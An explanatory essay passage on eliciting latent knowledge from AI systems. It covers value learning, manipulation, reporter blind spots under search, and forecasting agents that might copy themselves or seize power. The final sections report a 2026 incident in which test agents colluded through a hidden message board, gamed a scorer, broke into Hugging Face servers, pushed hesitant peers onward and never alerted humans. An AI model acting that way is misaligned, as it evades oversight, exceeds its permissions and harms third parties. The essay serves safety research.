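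## If the predictions are truthful, how are they turned into good decisions?

Even if one of these methods works, and people can get a true answer to any clear question about what a plan will do, they still have to choose a plan. Suppose the guard at the SmartVault has two. Plan A has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the diamond safe, but a 1 per cent chance of injuring a visitor. Plan B has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the diamond safe and injures nobody. Plan A is better if an injury is less than nine times as bad as losing the diamond. Forecasts don't include how bad one outcome is compared with the other, so two guards who agree on every probability could still choose different plans.

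The guard could ask the AI which plan is better. Christiano and colleagues call this the natural approach but think it requires too much, because the answer depends on what people value and sometimes on questions that nobody has settled. To judge a plan with effects over centuries, people might have to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, and they may not yet have the concepts for that.

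### The pointers problem

The AI could instead try to learn people's values from their judgements. John Wentworth describes how this can go wrong in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks this world as highly as one without a genocide. A few pictures from other worlds show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. From these rankings, the AI may learn that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

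Wentworth models a person as choosing actions that maximise the expected value of a utility function u(X). Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning the person doesn't observe them directly. For example, people want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. But they can only rank worlds by their estimate of u(X), given what they have seen. An AI that maximises this estimate will exploit anything that biases the estimate, such as which news reaches people.

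More pictures wouldn't solve this, because no picture can show whether a smile is genuine. Having people rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't solve it either. People can't work out all of an action's consequences, and some actions may not fit their understanding of the world, just as a premodern thinker couldn't have made sense of genetic engineering. An AI that inferred people's values from their behaviour would also miss some. Someone may care about the happiness of people they will never meet, but their behaviour won't show it if none of their choices affect those people.

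So the AI has to score the facts themselves, which requires knowing which facts a person's concepts refer to. Finding this out is the *pointers problem*. Some concepts refer to nothing. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses the person's model of the world, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in its own model. This is ontology mismatch again, applied to values. In 2020, Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

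A direct translator reports the AI's beliefs in human terms. This would solve the part of the problem that concerns diamonds and injured visitors, but it wouldn't determine what the AI should do about ghosts.

### Asking why a future looks good

Narrow elicitation doesn't cover ghosts, because it is limited to questions with an unambiguous answer. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. An AI doesn't need to identify the best future if it can keep people safe and give them time to become wise enough to answer the hard questions themselves. And as long as things are going well, nobody has to deal with borderline cases. If it is debatable whether the people in a predicted future are alive, something has already gone wrong, and the guard can reject the plan without settling the debate.

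What people most need to know is why a future looks good. Suppose the predicted footage shows people leading normal lives. The innocent explanation is that the AI met their needs and that working cameras recorded the result. But other explanations would produce the same footage:

- The recorded data don't come from the camera.
- The camera is pointing at a moving picture of people.
- The figures are machines built to look human, or actors trained to look happy.
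- The people are real, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

In each of these cases, the footage looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the innocent explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to describe them. An answer such as "it happened by chance" would be enough of a warning.

Asking for causes also helps with objects that are hard to define. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people can ask where it came from instead of arguing about whether it is really a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Similarly, people don't need a definition of "human" to ask whether the Alice in tomorrow's footage is there because today's Alice had an ordinary day.

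### Judging one day at a time

Christiano and colleagues use such questions to build a utility function. The person it serves, say Alice, never has to judge the distant future. She judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and whom she would trust to judge after that:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. These worlds contain people to whom Alice could delegate, mostly versions of herself from tomorrow.
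2. Alice asks narrow questions about these people. If the AI locks the door, tomorrow's Alice will have eaten, and if it doesn't, she will have missed a meal. So Alice prefers to delegate to the one who has eaten. She could also choose someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks that another person would decide more wisely.
3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would choose, and whom the next one would choose, for a large number of rounds.
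4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

If U(H, h) is how much person H would want person h to judge next, the sequence starts with Alice as H₀ and continues with

Hₜ₊₁ = the person h with the highest U(Hₜ, h).

The AI can act today without waiting for these rounds to take place, because the delegates exist only in its predictions. Alice doesn't need an opinion on alien life, because a delegate many rounds later will have had years to form one. She could also get help choosing her delegate. For example, two AI systems could debate which delegate is better, as long as they support their claims with answers to narrow questions.

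This version assumes that each action has one certain result. In reality, Alice would have to choose between probability distributions over delegates, and it isn't obvious how to combine the judgements of all the people who might come next. A delegate may also find that the AI has no way to get food that night, and wish it had done something else the day before. The AI should take such regrets into account when it acts, which complicates the scheme.

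### What the scheme assumes

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open on their behalf.
- People are content for AI systems to look after the basics and otherwise wait until future people have worked out what is good. Looking after the basics doesn't stop the AI from acquiring resources.
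- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people involved are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation.

The first two matter most if other AI systems are competing for power. If keeping Alice fed and safe slowed her AI down a lot, an AI that didn't look after anyone would overtake it.

A chain of delegates can also go wrong gradually. If each delegate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a bad successor, the chance of at least one bad choice over 30 years of daily choices is about 67 per cent. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already face it. Alice's actions today affect who she will be tomorrow, with or without an AI, and she can be as cautious about this as she is now.

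The AI also doesn't need to predict in detail what someone will think after thousands of rounds. It can keep people safe, gain influence for them, and let them use that influence once they know what they want. To do this, it only has to predict that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. An AI that wanted power for itself would have to plan in a similar way, because it would be gathering resources for future copies of itself to use.

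### Turning the judgements into a reward

In the third step of the Cakey plan, people use ELK to score possible futures, and developers then train a new AI on the scores. The utility function provides a way to produce those scores, in which people ask which delegates they would trust. Cakey's cakes could be any result that an AI might otherwise pursue at people's expense. Instead of training an agent on the scores, developers could use them to search through plans, as the SmartVault does.

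Training on the scores adds a possible source of error. People can score only a limited number of futures, so a reward model that imitates their scores has to estimate the rest. An AI trained on these estimates will tend towards futures that the reward model scores too highly.

### Manipulation that nobody notices

Alice can tell whether tomorrow's Alice has eaten, but she may not know whether someone has manipulated her. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Alice watches his ten-second advert. Five years later, after what looks like ordinary reflection, she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. The utility function depends on her conclusions, so a world full of paperclips would count as a success.

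Narrow elicitation can't detect this. Suppose somebody asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain influence him to say "7". The reporter may still call the choice random, because people have no better explanation for it. For the same reason, the reporter can't distinguish ordinary chance from a clever plan that works in ways people don't understand. It would still reveal, though, that Alice was dead and that someone had faked the footage.

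The proposed answer relies on manipulation being rare unless someone deliberately selects for it. Suppose Alice could watch any one of 1,000 adverts, including the marketer's, and beforehand has no reason to prefer one to another. After watching the marketer's, she would give a world full of paperclips 100 points out of 100, but after watching any one of the other 999, she would give it 5. Averaged over all 1,000 futures, the world's score is about 5.1. Alice can use this average without knowing how the marketer's advert works, or even that anyone tried to influence her.

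The average can also be wrong. Suppose people can think clearly only in air much like today's, and slowly go mad in most other mixtures, too slowly for anyone to notice. Averaging over all the mixtures would then make madness look like the normal result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI depart from the average if one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They don't want the AI to favour whatever would happen by default, because the default may include the marketer.

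The AI needs *counterfactual* predictions, of what would have happened if something had been different, to calculate the average. These are easy to get for the AI's own actions, because it already compares many of them. Predicting what Alice would have concluded if the marketer had chosen another advert is much harder, because the AI may know that a clever marketer exists without being able to list the adverts he considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the reasoning the AI uses to predict the effect of his choice will also cover the alternatives. They admit that this could remain an open problem even after narrow ELK is solved.

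Alice's own AI might manipulate her too, since making her easy to please may take less effort than earning money for her in a competitive economy. To prevent this, people in one predicted future would judge what happens in another. The AI then gains nothing by changing the people in the future being judged. However, the judges may not want the same things as the people whose lives they are judging.

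### What search does to small errors

All of this assumes that the reporter's answers are correct. Even very rare errors can make a disaster likely when the answers are used to search for the best-looking plan.

Suppose the SmartVault searches a million plans. One per cent of them, or 10,000, are good, and the other 990,000 only look good. The reporter approves all the good plans and catches 99.9 per cent of the bad ones, so 990 bad plans pass. If the guard picked an approved plan at random, the chance of picking a bad one would be 990/10,990, or 9 per cent.

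But the search picks the plan with the best predicted picture. A real diamond may have a shadow across it, whereas a faked picture can be perfect. Suppose people rate the pictures from good plans between 0 and 9, and the ratings of the fakes are spread evenly between 0 and 10. About 99 of the 990 fakes then score above 9, and one of them wins. The risk depends on how many plans the search tries:

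| Plans searched | Fakes that pass | Fakes that score above 9 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 990 | 99 | Practically 100% |

The reporter is equally accurate in every row. For a search of a million plans to produce fewer than one winning fake on average, the reporter could miss no more than about one fake in 99,000.

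This example treats the errors as random. A real reporter is more likely to have particular blind spots, and a search can find them even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Christiano and colleagues describe a plan that tampers with the camera in one specific way because only that kind of tampering causes a flawed reporter to report that the diamond is safe. They see a similar danger in choosing delegates. The person who looks most trustworthy may be unusually likely to choose badly, and Alice might do better to spread her trust over several people.

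Choosing the plan with the highest forecast can also mislead us, even if the forecasts contain only honest errors. Suppose a million plans all deserve 70 points out of 100, and an AI's estimates are typically off by 3 points in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 85. A perfect forecaster would allow for this by trusting extreme estimates less, but a trained system may not.

The guard can reduce the danger by adding a second reporter. If it also caught 99.9 per cent of the fakes, and its errors were independent of the first one's, only about one of the 990 would get past both. But two reporters trained on the same data would probably miss many of the same fakes. The guard could also search through fewer plans or choose at random from the approved ones, but would then lose some of the benefit of a capable planner.

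### Questions that people forget to ask

Even a perfect translator might report that a stolen diamond is safe. In *Is ELK enough?*, Adam Shimi (2022) considers a plan that permanently replaces all the sensor data with what the sensors would have shown if the AI had done nothing. After that, the real diamond doesn't affect anything the predictor has to predict, so the predictor no longer needs to track it. For efficiency, it might reuse the part of its model that tracked the real diamond to track the simulated one. If the guard then asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator looks up the only diamond in the model and answers "yes".

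The guard could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, since the predictor has to know this to take the shortcut. Shimi then describes a plan that builds a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the second AI will do, but it can foresee that the camera will keep showing a diamond, just as an ordinary chess player can't foresee Magnus Carlsen's moves but can foresee losing to him. The predictor may never work out whether the second AI will tamper with the sensors, so the guard would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could. Each time, there seems to be a question that would expose the plan, so Shimi doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable. He worries that nobody knows how many such questions there are.

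A commenter on Shimi's post objected that an AI can't use knowledge it doesn't have to betray people. Shimi answered that the part of the system that makes plans may know things that the predictor doesn't. Plagiarising an essay is easier than detecting the plagiarism by reading it, and similarly a planner may know that a plan is a trick when the predictor can't tell. If the planner and the predictor share most of their computation, the reporter can read both, and Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply to such a system. He concluded that solving ELK isn't enough for people who have no access to the planner.

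The SmartVault's planner is a simple search, so it has no hidden knowledge to read. But the search could still pick Shimi's plans, because they produce a good picture and a "yes" from the reporter. Asking the broader question of why the picture looks good might help. The reporter could not truthfully give the innocent explanation in either case, and the guard could reject any plan without one. This works only if the predictor's model still contains enough information to show that the innocent explanation is false.

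### Does ELK miss the hard part?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader objection in July 2022. He expects a *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. He argued that most research plans, including ELK, don't address this. He presented the case for ELK as the words of an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the people he criticised.

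In the plan as Soares describes it, developers train a reporter alongside the AI, use it to detect when the AI starts to consider deception, and train that behaviour away. He sees two problems:

- **The AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent.** Most of what people have learned in recent centuries is in their culture and not in their genes. If an AI improves in a similar way, developers may be unable to correct it quickly by adjusting its parameters.
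- **The reporter may stop understanding the AI.** Soares compares it to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scanners learn to read the visual cortex very well. Then one species invents language and mathematics, and the tools can't make sense of its thoughts about topology.

If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a very capable system, and developers would have to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

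Defenders of ELK reply that this misdescribes its purpose. They want an AI to answer narrow questions about what its actions will do, so that people can use the answers to build a good reward. They don't plan to ask it whether it is being deceptive, because it might not know. They regard the sharp left turn mainly as a problem of inner alignment. They also intend to update the reporter after every small step of training, so that it never has to interpret an entirely unfamiliar mind all at once.

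They have considered other ways an AI might gain abilities, such as searching internally for better strategies or designing new algorithms. Some of these pose real problems, but none they have examined looks fatal. An AI aligned up to that point would also want to keep its new methods of thinking aligned. They find the sharp left turn too vague to work on until somebody describes a particular computation an AI might perform and explains why a reporter would fail on it. The critics answer that describing the problem that precisely may be the hardest part of solving it.

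Soares also has an objection that applies even if people can get honest answers from a very capable AI. He argues that an AI that kept telling the truth through the sharp left turn would still have to be *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI could answer every question about its plans truthfully and still resist when people tried to stop it.

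## What dangers remain even when predictions are truthful and plans are scored well?

Even if people carried out every step of the Cakey plan perfectly, the agent they trained might still seek power once it was in use, as Christiano and colleagues admit. An honest predictor offers a possible defence, since people could ask it to predict the agent's behaviour before switching the agent on.

One possible defence is to ask an honest predictor what the agent will do before switching the agent on.

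### Asking what an agent will do

Such questions work best if they are about events. "Is the agent deceptive?" depends on what counts as deception, whereas "Will the agent copy itself to an outside computer this week?" has a clear answer.

If the predictor and the agent are separate systems, the predictor has to infer how the agent will act from evidence such as its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues showed that the same past behaviour can be compatible with opposite choices in new conditions. Suppose one in 50 agents with this agent's record would seek power. A well-informed predictor would then give a 2 per cent chance that this agent will. That is a good reason not to switch the agent on, but the predictor can't determine whether this agent is one of those that would seek power.

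Even very small risks add up. Suppose each copy of the agent has a one in 100,000 chance of trying to escape on a given day, and a company runs 10,000 copies. If the copies decide independently, the chance that at least one tries within 30 days is about 95 per cent.

A system that is both the predictor and the agent has better evidence about itself. An agent that plans far ahead has to consider its later actions, because a step today may be worth taking only if certain others follow. Christiano and colleagues rely on this for their utility function, which depends on answers to questions like "What would I say next week if you took this action now and that one later?" They aren't sure an AI could answer such questions, and find it plausible only because a long-range planner must consider such cases at least implicitly.

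An agent that already plans to seize power probably knows it, so an honest report would reveal the plan. However, the agent might form such a plan only after making its report. It could honestly report on Monday that it expects to behave, then come across a password on Thursday and form a plan to seize power.

The agent's conduct may also depend on what it predicts. Suppose it will copy itself if it gets the chance, and people will shut it down if it says so. Then neither answer to "Will you copy yourself?" would be true, because people would shut it down if it said "yes" and leave it free to copy itself if it said "no". A conditional question avoids this problem, as it did with the epidemic. The agent can truthfully answer "yes" to "Will you copy yourself if we leave you running?"

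An agent can also make its answer true by changing what it does. When people ask whether it will copy itself this week, it can truthfully say "no" and wait until next week to do it. Asking about the next ten years makes waiting less attractive, but an agent that answers honestly may still change its mind later.

What people can do with a warning depends on how much power the agent already has. To prevent a takeover, they don't need an agent that shares all their values. They could keep it out of positions from which it could take over, make sure it doesn't want to, or make sure an attempt would fail. Forecasts help with the first and the last by showing which permissions are dangerous, but they don't change what the agent wants, and they come too late if nobody can still stop it. Refusing every permission would be safe, but the agent would then be of little use.

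### Questions nobody asks

An honest system answers the questions people ask it, but it doesn't have to volunteer anything. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania that might be making tiny drones to kill people. Suppose the owners ask what the factory will cost, whether it will fill its orders and whether the workers will be safe. Every answer could be true and reassuring, and the owners might never ask what else the factory makes.

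The best reply is to ask about outcomes instead of mechanisms. A truthful answer to "Will the people who live here still be alive and free in ten years?" would expose the drones, as well as a poison or virus that nobody had thought of. A short list of such questions covers many plans, but it misses harm that comes after ten years or affects something not on the list.

People could also ask the system whether any fact about the plan would make them reject it if they knew. This goes beyond narrow elicitation, because the system has to predict their reaction. But Christiano and colleagues expect a similar task, pointing out how human labellers may be wrong, to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will think.

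Some events can't appear on any list because people have no concepts for them. Christiano and colleagues accept this gap, but it is narrower than it sounds because people can sometimes tell that something is wrong without understanding what happened. Suppose someone asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". The usual explanation is that Bob learned the answer and remembers it. If a tiny machine has replaced that part of his brain and makes him say "Paris", that explanation is plainly false. An honest system could not give it, and its absence would alert people even if they couldn't understand the machine.

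The gap remains where people had no explanation to begin with, and it also leaves room for subtle manipulation. For harmful changes that no adversary designed, Christiano and colleagues suggest caution, such as agreements among AIs to change things slowly.

### Honest answers from a system that doesn't know

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what an AI knows. One of their informal signs that an AI knows a fact is that something in its computation tracks the fact and thereby helps the AI do its job. Tracking a gas leak in the basement would not help the SmartVault's predictor do its job if the leak never affects the camera image.

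Suppose the guard asks whether the building has a leak, and it does. The predictor honestly gives a 2 per cent chance, the usual rate for such buildings, but the guard could easily mistake this answer for the result of an inspection.

The difference matters for the decision. If an undetected leak would cost $100,000, a 2 per cent chance of one means an expected loss of $2,000. A $500 inspection that finds every leak is then worth paying for if repairs are cheap. But if the 2 per cent remains after a thorough inspection, another one will probably achieve little. So the guard should also consider how much the estimate would change if someone went to look.

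This doesn't help if the system has a false model of the world, because it may then be confidently wrong about that too.

### More decisions than people can check

Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day. A person checking one action a minute without breaks would need 19 years to review a single day's actions.

People can leave the routine questions to software, such as the guardrail built on a predictor, and review only the doubtful cases. If agents take 10 million actions a day and the software refers one in 100,000 to people, they have a manageable 100 to judge each day. But a harmful plan may consist of actions that each look harmless, so someone also has to consider their combined effect. The agents also have to wait for the reply, which slows the work for whoever runs them.

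### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them off the internet, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found an unintended way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

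Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Their reason was a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they got their answers. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, and had drawn this conclusion from a paper about the test. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the answers they already had. An agent that explained its plan truthfully would have described what it was doing accurately but been wrong about why it was necessary.

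Several simple questions might have helped:

| When | Question | What an honest answer might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing resumed on 7 July | What do these agents do when a task is blocked? | Agents had already got round restrictions in May and June |
| 8 July, when an agent got stuck | Can you still solve this task as instructed? | No |
| 8 to 10 July | Are you using anything the task doesn't allow? | Messages from other agents, and the internet |
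| 11 July | Whose servers are these, and who gave permission? | Hugging Face's, and nobody |

The first question would have suited a separate predictor with access to the training records. An agent starting its task on 7 July may not have had any thoughts about Hugging Face to report.

The second looks the most useful. The agent that started the main message board had already concluded that its task was impossible when it first asked the others for help. If someone had asked it then and let it stop, it would have had less reason to look for a workaround. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising broken tasks and either asking for clarification or stopping.

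Forecasts from 8 July might have been out of date by 11 July, because the agents influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI reports that it carried on after another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, though a few refused. People would have had to think to ask what each agent would do if others told it to go ahead.

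One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied.

By the time of the attack, the agents often knew they were exceeding their task. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. So people could not have relied on the agents to volunteer the facts.

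However, the agents had written much of this in their reasoning. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors, partly with this incident in mind. Still, the agents seldom tried to hide from people, so this attack was a much easier case than the ones ELK is meant for.

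The investigation afterwards came closer to the ELK problem, because Wijk and colleagues would have benefited from a system whose reports they could trust. There were about 1,300 records, most very long, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it lied to them.

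Their investigation did not cover the important question of whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants such inquiries to address it. Records of what happened can't settle the question, but an honest and well-informed forecast of the agents' conduct could help.

### Developers who skip the method

As Christiano and colleagues define the problem, a solution to ELK must be cheap to train and leave the AI about as fast and as good at its job as before. If honest reports made an agent 10 per cent slower, a hospital might accept the delay, but a trading firm that competes on speed probably wouldn't.

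Developers may also have technical reasons to leave out a safeguard. OpenAI switched off some safeguards in the July tests to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Since the attack, OpenAI has added new controls and paused some training, which it says caused significant costs and delays. A competitor that doesn't accept such delays can move ahead, at least until it also has an accident.

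### Owners who want to do harm

A truthful predictor is as useful to a thief as to the guard, because the thief could ask it which plan would get the diamond out unnoticed. The thief would want the same kind of answer that ELK is meant to provide.

OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately and considers this a credible near-term threat. In July, the agents wasted much of their effort on a scorer that didn't work as they thought. A criminal with accurate predictions could avoid such mistakes. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous questions, and refusing isn't dishonest, but an owner who controls the training can remove the refusals.

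### Decision-makers who disregard warnings

Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in the same hacking test that were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

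After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system, and the repair also erased the messages. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. People had the information about these signs without needing access to a model's hidden beliefs, but it either didn't reach those who could have stopped the tests or didn't persuade them to.

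OpenAI has since made severe warnings harder to ignore. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false, so a pause no longer depends on someone being convinced of the danger. But if most warnings are false, they will often stop expensive work for nothing, and the people who pay for that work will want to relax the rule.
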